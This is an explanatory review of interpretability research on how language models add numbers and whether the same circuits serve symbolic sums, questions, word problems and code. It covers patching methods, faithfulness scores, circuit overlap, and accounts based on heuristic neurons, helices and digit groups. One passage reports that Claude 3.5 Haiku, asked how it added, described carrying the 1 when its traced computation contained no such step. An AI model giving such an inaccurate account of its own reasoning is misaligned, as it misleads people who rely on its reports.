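# Do language models add numbers the same way when the question is worded differently?

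## The question and the methods used to look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the prompt "20 + 40 =", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and in a capable model "60" gets by far the highest. Training on a very large body of text adjusted the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it produced correct continuations of this kind. Because no programmer wrote a rule for addition into the model, researchers have to work out afterwards what computation the parameters carry out. The field that tries to do this is called mechanistic interpretability. Arithmetic is a popular test case in the field because the right answer is always known and problems are easy to generate in large numbers.

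Most of this work has used sums in symbols. But the same sum can reach a model in many wordings:

| Wording | The sum of 20 and 40 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic prompt | 20 + 40 = |
| Question prompt | What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer: |
| Question prompt with labels | Question: How much is 20 plus 40? Answer: |
| Word problem | Sam has 20 marbles and wins 40 more. The number of marbles Sam has now is |
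| Python code | print(20 + 40)  # prints |
| Number words | twenty plus forty equals |

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses the two question prompts exactly as they appear in the table. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compares symbols with word problems and code (the marbles and the line of Python only illustrate those types). *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) spells the numbers out in English, Spanish and Italian. Earlier work often treated wording as noise. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, writes every sum in six phrasings and pools them to isolate behaviour that does not depend on any one phrasing.

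A model that answers 60 to every wording of 20 + 40 could get there in different ways. It could have stored "20 + 40 = 60" as a stock phrase. It could use one set of internal parts to add numbers in symbols and another to add them in questions. Or it could convert every wording into a common internal form and do the same computation on it. Testing many sums makes the stock phrase implausible, because few texts contain all the thousands of pairs of two-digit numbers, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two possibilities. As de Varda and colleagues point out, any behaviour is compatible with infinitely many internal mechanisms. Errors don't identify the mechanism either. A model that adds correctly in symbols but fails in words may lack the machinery for words, or it may have working machinery that receives a garbled input.

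The experiments test only answers that a model gives immediately, without writing out its steps. They don't cover every way a model can add, because a model that writes out its steps can use its own text as scratch paper. In these experiments, the model has to do the whole computation before it produces the first piece of the answer. Researchers also need access to every internal value, so they use open models, nearly all with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

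### From prompt to answer

A tokenizer, a fixed program outside the neural network, first cuts a prompt into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a set vocabulary. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. In the Llama 3 models, an open family from Meta, every integer from 0 to 999 is a single token, which is why Naganna and colleagues chose them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, have no single token for most two- and three-digit numbers, so Rai and colleagues ran their arithmetic experiments only on Llama.

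If "60" takes up two tokens, the model only has to produce the "6" in the step right after the prompt, so an experiment confined to that step misses the "0". De Varda and colleagues, who study models from six families, handle this by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Spelled-out numbers add another complication because a word like "forty-four" usually takes up several tokens, which spreads the operand (a number to be added) over several places in the prompt.

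The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers: 12 of them in the smallest GPT-2, 32 in Llama-3-8B. A layer never overwrites a vector. It adds to it:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Attention heads add to it by moving information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones, so a head at the "=" sign can bring in information from the position of "20" or "40". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds to it by transforming the information at each position separately.

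An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an input pattern k and an output vector v. Its activation H = σ(x · k), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, measures how well the current vector x matches k. The neuron then adds H times v to the stream. For instance, a neuron might activate when the result lies in a certain range and raise the scores of the numbers in that range.

The model predicts the next token using only the final-layer vector at the last token of the prompt, called the answer position. This token is the "=" in the symbolic prompt and the colon after "Answer" in the question prompts. From that vector, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities. Because the operands come earlier in the prompt, attention has to move information about them to the answer position at some layer. This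 movement is the routing of the operands. The answer position is a natural place for researchers to look because every prompt has one, even though prompts with different wordings vary in length and have few positions in common.

Every part of the model adds its output to a shared stream, so that output can reach any part in a later layer. The model is therefore a network of nodes (heads and MLPs, or single neurons) and edges (the connections from each node to later ones). A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that carries out a given behaviour. The number of nodes depends heavily on which unit is used. The models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

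### Patching

How does one tell which parts belong to the circuit? Watching which parts are active is not enough, as a part may be active without affecting the answer. Researchers intervene instead. The basic technique is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out as a procedure. With one of the prompt pairs that Rai and colleagues use, it goes like this:

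1. Take a clean prompt, "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:", and a corrupted one of the same length, "What is the addition of 31 and 12? Answer:".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but at one chosen part put in the value saved from the clean run.
4. See how far the output has moved from 43 towards 60. The usual measure is the logit of 60 minus the logit of 43.
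5. Repeat for every part of interest.

If one replacement moves the answer most of the way to 60, that part's value was sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. The experimenter can also put corrupted values into the clean run to find which parts are necessary for that behaviour. The two tests can disagree. If a later part works only when both A and B supply the right input, restoring A alone doesn't fix the answer, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If the right input from either A or B is enough, restoring A fixes the answer, but corrupting A has no effect because B still supplies the right input. Such backups do occur in real models.

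Patching finds only parts whose values differ between the two prompts. With the pair above, it will find parts that depend on which numbers the prompt contains, but it will miss parts that respond to the prompt being a question or being about addition, because their values are the same in both prompts. de Varda and colleagues instead change the sign, comparing 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. The operands stay the same and the operation changes, so this comparison does not pick out a neuron that merely holds the value 44. Either method's results could be called the addition circuit, but there is no reason to expect both to find the same parts. Both methods also use the same wording in the clean and corrupted prompts, so they exclude parts that only handle phrasing before any comparison between wordings begins.

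The trouble with activation patching is its cost. Each part needs a run of its own, which is affordable for a few hundred heads and hopeless for hundreds of thousands of neurons over many prompts. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut from elementary calculus. A gradient gives the rate at which the output measure changes when an internal value changes slightly. If the measure were a straight-line function of that value, one could multiply the rate by the size of the replacement and skip the run:

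estimated effect of part i = (aᵢ(clean) − aᵢ(corrupted)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of the part, M is the output measure, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. If a neuron's activation is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Two forward runs and one backward pass (the standard procedure for computing gradients) give these quantities for every part of the model at once.

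The estimate treats the model as linear, although the model is not. Nanda finds the estimate decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but poor for an entire residual stream, and recommends using it to generate hypotheses that slower methods then check. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two kinds of situation in which it gives important parts a low score. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), compared the estimated and true effects of edges and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice too large on average. These errors matter less when the estimate is only used to make a shortlist. Naganna and colleagues use it to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, which they then rank by exact patching. de Varda and colleagues rely on the estimate for their main results but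 repeat the central test with real replacements.

### Scoring the connections

The same approach works for edges, where it is called edge attribution patching. The score for the edge from part u to part v is the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient with respect to v's input. In GPT-2 small, this replaces 32,491 separate interventions with a few passes through the model. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) showed that the method has a weakness and fixed it.

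The weakness is flat gradients. Suppose a part's activation is 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the answer is unaffected until the activation falls below 4, after which it collapses. Replacing 10 with 0 would ruin the answer. Yet the slope at 10 is zero, so the estimate, if it uses the slope on the clean prompt, is zero too. The remedy is to measure the slope at several points along the way, a technique known as integrated gradients. In steps:

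1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every part.
2. Construct m blends of the two prompts, evenly spaced from corrupted to clean. One cannot blend words, but one can blend the vectors that stand for them.
3. For each blend, compute the gradient of the loss L, which is the output measure with its sign reversed, with respect to the input of v.
4. Average these gradients and multiply by the change in u's output.

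score(u → v) = (u corrupted − u clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂v, with the gradient at blend k

Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough. In the example, if the activation changes in proportion to the blend, the five points lie at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the first falls on the slope. Across their six language tasks, the new scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching, always higher than that of the old scores. On one task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, the old method produced circuits that failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. The new method remains in common use. Rai and colleagues use it to find their arithmetic circuits, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same flat-gradient fault and the same remedy.

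The scores only rank components, so researchers have to choose how many to keep. Rai and colleagues keep the top 5 per cent of edges for their main comparisons. de Varda and colleagues keep the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons at the answer position and leave out attention. Naganna and colleagues keep up to 200 neurons in each of the later layers. These are different kinds of object, so a result about one may not apply to another. For example, two wordings could use the same neurons to form the sum but different attention heads to bring in the operands.

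### Faithfulness

To test whether a chosen circuit can produce the behaviour on its own, researchers ablate every part of the model outside the circuit, which means removing that part's specific contribution. They then check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

Researchers can remove a part's contribution in several ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero, which is simple but can put the model in states it never enters in normal operation. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average value over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the part's value on a corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts used and keep what is constant. When every prompt words the sum the same way, a circuit can therefore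 pass the test without containing any parts that process the wording, because the ablated parts still supply that information.

Mueller and colleagues express the outcome as a fraction:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

The quantity m is the output measure, usually the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer to the corrupted prompt. m(full) is its value in the intact model, m(C) its value when only the circuit C is left, and m(empty) its value with everything ablated. Suppose the intact model scores 8, the circuit 7 and the empty circuit −2. The empty circuit can score below zero because the replacement values come from the corrupted prompt and push the output toward that prompt's answer. Faithfulness is then (7 + 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.9, which means the circuit recovers nine tenths of the difference in score between the empty circuit and the full model.

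The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some parts of a model make the correct answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out may outperform the full model. If m(C) = 9, for example, the score is 1.1. The score is negative when a circuit performs worse than no circuit at all, so m(C) = −3 gives −0.1. Negative scores are a real possibility when researchers test a circuit found on one kind of prompt on another kind.

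A score of 0.9 depends on how the circuit is tested as well as on the circuit itself. Miller and colleagues re-tested published circuits and found that the score depended heavily on seemingly technical choices, such as whether to ablate nodes or edges and which values to substitute for the ablated ones. Studies also define the score differently. Naganna and colleagues divide the logit of the correct answer by the largest logit, and they leave all attention heads and the earlier layers intact when they test a circuit. This test is easier than one in which the circuit must also bring the operands to the answer position, so a high score in their study and a high score in that of Rai and colleagues are separate findings.

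### Overlap

The most direct way to compare two circuits is to count the parts they have in common. The usual statistic is the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no parts in common. Between these extremes, it is lower than most people would guess. If two circuits have 100 parts each and share 50, their union has 150 parts, so J is 0.33, even though each circuit shares half its parts with the other. For two circuits of equal size that share a fraction s of their parts, J = s / (2 − s), so s = 2J / (1 + J). If J is 0.5, two such circuits share two thirds of their parts.

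Some overlap arises by chance. If two random sets each hold a fraction p of all the parts, a given part is in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap is about p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p), which is 0.026 for circuits with 5 per cent of the parts and 0.005 for circuits with 1 per cent. An overlap of 0.1 is therefore four times chance for the larger circuits and twenty times chance for the smaller ones, so raw figures from studies with different cut-offs are not comparable. Naganna and colleagues compare three sets at once, for which the overlap expected by chance is far lower, roughly p²/3.

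Chance is a low baseline for overlap, however. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, mostly because nearly every task uses the same MLP blocks. A high overlap between such circuits for sums written in symbols and sums worded as questions would therefore be weak evidence of shared addition. A better baseline is the overlap with a task that doesn't involve sums. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

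Low overlap is ambiguous too, because two lists of edges can differ without the model having done anything different. When Li and Subramani applied two discovery methods to the same task in the same model, the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.23. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the same task with as few common edges as possible. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each got every case right on their own. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 0.041, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. This shows that a model can contain more than one sufficient circuit for a task. It doesn't show that ordinary methods return unrelated circuits from one run to the next, because the search penalised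 shared edges.

For these reasons Hanna and colleagues advise researchers to run the circuit from one task on the other task and measure its faithfulness there. Applied to wordings, this test of circuit transfer would check whether a circuit found on symbols, for example, remains faithful on questions. Overlap predicts the result well only when it is very high or very low. Their circuits for naming a country from its capital and for naming the category a word belongs to had a node overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. A symmetrical statistic like the Jaccard index cannot show such a difference. One-way transfer also does not prove that the model does the same thing in both tasks, since a larger circuit may succeed because it contains most of what the smaller one needs,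 and the category circuit was much larger.

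## How models add when the sum is written in symbols

Most of what researchers know about how language models add internally comes from prompts such as "36 + 59 =". Several groups have studied the same few open models and largely agree on where the sum forms, but they give different accounts of how.

### From the number tokens to the answer position

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, drew the picture that later studies start from. They worked mainly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They applied activation patching to one attention layer or one MLP at a time, at one token at a time, using pairs of prompts with different numbers. The results suggested three steps:

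1. At the number tokens, the first MLP encodes each operand.
2. At the last token of the prompt, attention in layers 11 to 18 brings in information about the operands.
3. Also at the last token, later MLPs, above all those in layers 19 and 20, add information about the result.

To test whether an MLP in layer 19 matters merely because it passes the operands along, Stolfo and colleagues patched between sums with equal results, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Since both sums equal 32, swapping the values of a part that holds the result should do almost nothing, while swapping those of a part that holds the operands should still affect the model's output. The MLPs in the upper half of the model at the last token accounted for 40.2 per cent of the effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale) when the results differed, but 4.4 per cent when they were equal. The attention layers with the largest effects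 were much the same in both tests, as one would expect if they carry operands. Information about the operation took the same route. When two prompts differed only in the operation, the large effects appeared in early MLPs at the operation word, then in attention and late MLPs at the last token.

Only one of the study's six templates for addition was symbolic. The others were "The sum of n1 and n2 is" and four questions with the labels "Q:" and "A:", such as "How much is n1 plus n2?". Each prompt began with two solved examples of the same operation. The study pooled the templates when it reported effects, so the results suggest that the three steps describe addition across the six templates taken together. They don't show whether a model uses the same heads and neurons within those layers for each wording.

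In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used prompts of exactly four tokens, such as "226 - 68 =", with no solved examples. In Llama-3-8B they found three attention heads that serve all four basic operations. Head 21 in layer 16 copies from the first operand, head 13 in layer 15 from the second, and head 2 in layer 2 from the operation sign. Together with three other heads and the MLPs, they make up an addition circuit with a faithfulness of 0.97 under mean ablation. The circuit worked just as well when the researchers blocked all earlier information from reaching the tokens that the three heads read, so each head copies information about that one token. A simple classifier could read the answer from the model's internal vectors only at the last token, and only from layer 16 on, where this model's calculation stage begins.

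The sign has to arrive by then as well, though it can be hard to detect. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave the 44-layer model GPT-NeoX-20B prompts such as "Please calculate 143 + 81 =" and converted the vector at the last token into a prediction after every layer. One of the operands often became the top prediction after an attention layer, on average around layer 21, but never after an MLP. The plus sign surfaced reliably only at layer 37, about where the correct sum also began to appear. When they replaced the attention output at layer 14 with its value from a subtraction prompt, the probability of the correct sum dropped by more than 30 per cent, which shows that the operation had reached the last token long before the "+" became readable there.

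### Many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues then asked how the late MLPs turn the operands into an answer. They patched single neurons and found that 200 per layer, about 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. For each of these they plotted the activation against every pair of operands. Many of the plots showed a simple pattern:

- A neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.
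- Some neurons respond to a remainder, for example when the first operand is even.
- Others respond to a digit pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- A few respond when the two operands are equal. In subtraction, such neurons raise the score of 0.

Several neurons together determine the answer. For 226 − 68, the range neuron favours every result from 150 to 180. If a second neuron favours results from 140 to 160 and a third favours results that end in 8, 158 is the only number that all three favour. Neurons that respond to only one operand often don't favour any answer directly, but seem to supply information that later neurons use.

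An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the selected neurons to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems the rule applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It fell less on other problems. The drop was only partial because several rules support each answer. The researchers call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and a memorised table. It also partly explains the model's mistakes. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but together those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer.

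Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, argue for a similar conclusion based on how models learn. In multi-digit multiplication, models master the first and last digits of the answer early but struggle with the middle ones, which are harder to predict from a few input digits. This supports the idea that models pick up shortcuts, though the evidence is from multiplication rather than addition.

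The neuron account describes which results a neuron responds to, such as those between 150 and 180, but it doesn't explain how information about the result got into the neuron's input vector. The families of rules are also limited to patterns that people recognised in the plots, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the vectors instead of the neurons. They ran GPT-J on the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for regularities in the vector that stands for each number. One direction grew roughly in a straight line with the number, at least up to 99. Others rose and fell with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100 and modelled the vector of a number a as

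helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) has nine entries, one for the line and two for each period. C is a matrix, fitted to the model, that places these nine quantities in the residual stream. A line together with one circle makes a corkscrew, hence the name helix. With four circles it is easier to imagine four dials, each with a hand that returns to its starting point after 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. To add two numbers, one adds the angles on each dial:

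| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What the dial gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, up to multiples of 100 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

In principle, the dial of 100 and the straight line are enough to determine the answer. But 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on the dial of 100, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish. The dials of 10 and 2 separate them more clearly, by 36° and 180°.

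A helix could fit the vector without the model using it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted helix, in place of the real vector, into a run on a different sum. Patching in the real vector raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. Removing the helix from the vector did about as much harm as removing the whole vector.

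In GPT-J, the stages correspond to those Stolfo and colleagues described. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of both operands to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for answers. The activity of the most important neurons rises and falls with the same four periods as the helices. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with values from the fitted formula, the model kept about three quarters of the performance it had with the actual inputs.

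This evidence does not show the rotation itself. Adding angles requires an identity such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which multiplies values from one operand by values from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the MLPs do something like this, but they found only the inputs and output of the addition and could not isolate the step between them. The helix of the sum also explains less of the behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods in the same model.

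### A rough sum and a last digit

Researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". *Circuit Tracing* describes their method, which replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then tracks how its units, called features, influence one another. The researchers found two parallel paths.

On the rough path, features for adding something near 57 feed one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which in turn feeds a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for operands that end in 6 and in 9 feed one for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. The feature for the pair works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The two paths combine to give 95. Neither would be enough alone, but if the rough path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as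 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method and said that it had carried the 1, but the traced paths contain no such step.

The features come from an imitation of the MLPs, so the original MLPs may not work that way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reduces this doubt by finding the same types of feature as single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For example, one neuron in layer 21 tracks the last digit of the sum. The prompts in that experiment phrased the sum as an instruction, so these neurons are not limited to sums written only in symbols.

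### One digit at a time

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether models process digits separately, as people do when they add in columns. Llama-3-8B reads 347 and writes 578 as single tokens, so nothing in its input or output forces it to separate the digits. The researchers selected neurons whose activation distinguished a particular pair of units digits, such as 7 + 1, from other pairs, and did the same for tens and hundreds. They then took the units neurons' values from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 and inserted them into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. The output became 573, which has the units digit of 773 and the tens and hundreds digits of 578.

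Such clean swaps don't always happen. Llama-3-8B's answer changed to exactly the intended number in 51 per cent of cases for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. On average, about 60 per cent of a layer's neurons in Llama-3-8B belonged to a digit group, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5 per cent. This is at least partly because the two teams selected neurons differently. Baeumel and colleagues kept neurons whose activity varied with the digits, whether or not they affected the answer, while Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer.

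Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that a model's vector for a number encodes the number's digits. For each digit, they trained a probe that maps the vector to a point on a circle with ten positions. In Llama-3-8B, the probes recovered all the digits of unseen numbers 91 per cent of the time, while similar probes for other bases mostly stayed below 20 per cent. When they used the probes to change one digit of x in the prompt "x + 0 =", the model gave exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, though about half of the results were close. The digits therefore play some causal role, but the model probably represents the number in other ways too.

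The digit circles are closely related to the helix. The units circle is the dial of period 10. The tens circle is the dial of period 100 with the units ignored, so 36 sits at 108° on the tens circle, as 30 would, but at 129.6° on the dial. This difference matters when a sum has a carry. Adding 36 and 59 on the dial of period 100 gives 95 directly, but adding their tens digits on the tens circle gives 3 + 5 = 8, and something else has to add the carried 1 to make 9.

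### The problem of carrying

Baeumel and colleagues used sums without carries for their main experiments. In a further test, they took the units neurons' values from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and inserted them into 347 + 231 = 578. If those neurons included the carry, the output should have become 582, but it shifted mostly towards 572. The units neurons changed the units digit but not the tens digit, so the carry must come from somewhere else.

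*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) turns this into a general objection. No study has yet found a representation that changes an output digit and also updates the carry correctly, and most have avoided carries. The circuits found so far might therefore be incidental to how the model adds. The objection is strongest against the digit account, which needs a carry that researchers have not located. It is weaker against the helix and two-path accounts, where the carry is not a separate step. The rotation in the helix account and the rough sum in the two-path account still need explaining.

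One candidate comes from Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave the open model Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined the final layer as the model produced the answer digit by digit. The vectors formed ten clusters, one for each output digit. Within a cluster they separated by the incoming carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2 when three numbers are added. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

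carry potential = (next column to the right) / 10 + (the column after that) / 100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole part, 1. In the map of the vectors, position changed smoothly with the potential, and mistakes lay in the gaps between clusters. An error would then occur when noise pushes the potential across a whole number. For example, if the potential is 0.98 and noise adds 0.03, the model carries 1 instead of 0, and the digit comes out one too high. This fits Levy and Geva's finding that when Llama-3-8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, since a tens or hundreds digit that is off by one produces such an error.

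A graded carry would make the digit account more like the other two, because the potential is roughly an estimate of the part of the sum to the right. But Qwen3-4B was producing a long answer one digit at a time, and the same may not hold when Llama-3-8B produces a three-digit sum in one step. Two other studies from 2026 also suggest caution in applying findings from one setting to another. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained on addition from scratch, whether periodic number vectors appear depends on the tokenizer. If an answer takes several tokens, the model must solve remainder problems, which lead to circles. If it takes one token, several strategies work, and which vectors emerge depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model, trained only on multiplication,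 that forms an explicit carry when spaces separate the digits of the answer. It attributes the contrast with large general models to their training data, which never required systematic carrying.

### One mechanism or several

Much of the apparent conflict arises because these accounts describe the model at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is active when the result ends in 5 a heuristic neuron. The same neuron also fits the dial of period 10, Anthropic's exact path and the units group of Baeumel and colleagues. Similarly, a neuron that is active for a range of results fits the slow dial, the rough path or the hundreds group. In Llama-3-8B, Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits. *Arithmetic in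 the Wild* (2026) connects neurons to the helix by finding that Llama has few addition neurons and that they fall into groups by period. On this reading, the helix describes the information in the vector, and the heuristic neurons are some of the parts that read and write that information.

They still disagree about what happens between the operands and the answer. If MLPs 14 to 18 of GPT-J first build one representation of the sum, the later neurons only read it, and "heuristic" is a misleading name for them. If the model instead uses a table with an entry for each pair of final digits, it stores many separate facts, any of which could be missing or wrong. Anthropic's tracing found such entries in Claude, while nobody has isolated the rotation in GPT-J. The evidence for a table is therefore more direct so far, although it comes from a different model. Both accounts could be true, since a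 table of final digits is one way to add angles on a dial with ten positions.

### Which steps depend on the wording

The prompts behind these accounts differ less than one might wish:

| Account | Main model | How the sum was put |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps (Stolfo and colleagues) | GPT-J | five templates in words, one in symbols, after two solved examples |
| Heuristic neurons (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | four bare tokens |
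| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J | symbols, with added instructions |
| Two paths (Anthropic) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | symbols after "calc:" |
| Digit groups (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | symbols, after one solved example |

The encoding of the numbers depends least on the question's wording. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Levy and Geva, found their circles by giving the model single numbers on their own, so the same encoding should be available as long as a question keeps its numbers in digits. Word order can still add information to the encoding. In "20 + 40 =", the 20 comes before the plus sign, and because attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, its vector cannot contain the operation. In "What is the sum of 20 and 40?", the word "sum" comes before both numbers and could have influenced their vectors.

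Changes in wording are more likely to affect routing. In a four-token prompt, the first operand is always the first token of the sum, so the experiments don't show whether head 21 in layer 16 of Llama-3-8B attends to it because it is a number or because of its position. In a question, the operands appear elsewhere, with other words between and after them. A head that relies on position would miss them, and other heads would have to route them instead.

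The calculation stage needs the operation as well as the numbers, since 36 and 59 give 95 when added and −23 when subtracted. How far its neurons specialise in one operation is unclear. Nikankin and colleagues describe about 45 per cent of each operation's important neurons as unique to it. Yet they report an average overlap of 0.54 between two operations, which means that the two share about 70 per cent of their neurons if the sets are of equal size. Baeumel and colleagues found that addition and subtraction share far fewer, from 9 to 20 per cent of the top 100 neurons in a layer, depending on the digit. Whichever estimate is right, some signal for "add" has to select among the neurons or change what they do.

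The accounts suggest different effects if the signal to add is weaker in a question. If the model uses many separate rules, some neurons could respond to the new wording while others don't, so reuse would be a matter of degree. Naganna and colleagues test this by comparing the rule families across wordings. If the model uses a single helix for the sum, the wording should matter up to the layers that build the helix, and the later layers, which only read the sum, should work as before. The digit groups suggest a similar division, though the effect on the carry is unknown. All the accounts require the operation to reach the answer position before the sum starts to form. In Llama-3-8B, head 2 in layer 2 fetches the operation from the "+" sign. In a question without that sign, the word "plus", "sum" or "addition" has to deliver an equivalent signal, by the same head or another route, before around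 layer 16.

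## Three views of what happens when the wording changes, and what would tell them apart

Three main accounts describe how a model gets from "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" to 60. In the first, the model forms the sum with the same parts it uses for "20 + 40 =". In the second, it calculates with the same parts but reads the question with different ones. In the third, it may do partly or wholly different computations for the two prompts. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the studies behind them examined different sections of the model.

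### The same neurons for every wording

Naganna and colleagues argue for a single mechanism. When a model solves a problem in one wording and fails it in another, they attribute the failure mostly to a shared circuit being in the wrong state, rather than to a separate circuit for the second wording. They report that the same small set of neurons in late layers is used for symbols, word problems and code, and that copying these neurons' activations from a successful run in one wording corrects most failures in another.

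The account of heuristic neurons makes it plausible that a model uses the same neurons for different wordings. A neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 is as useful for a question in words as for a symbolic prompt, because its rule doesn't depend on the wording. A model with a separate set of these neurons for each wording would need many times as many.

The claim covers only the later MLPs at the answer position, and Naganna and colleagues leave routing to future work. Their experiments do not establish the stronger version of the view, that the same parts carry out the whole computation from the number tokens to the answer.

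### One calculation, different ways of reading

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, divide the model's work into stages. In the early layers, the model can build each token's vector without information about the other numbers in the sum. In a few middle layers, attention carries the numbers to the answer position, where the remaining layers calculate the sum. The calculation stage needs only the numbers and the operation, so it could work the same way for any wording, as long as both reach it.

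Some wordings make delivery harder than others. "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" names the operation, but in "Sam has 20 marbles and wins 40 more" the model has to infer addition from "wins". Mamidanna and colleagues found that a model cut down to these stages still answers short questions but fails on word problems and Python. They suggest those wordings need further components to interpret the text or code.

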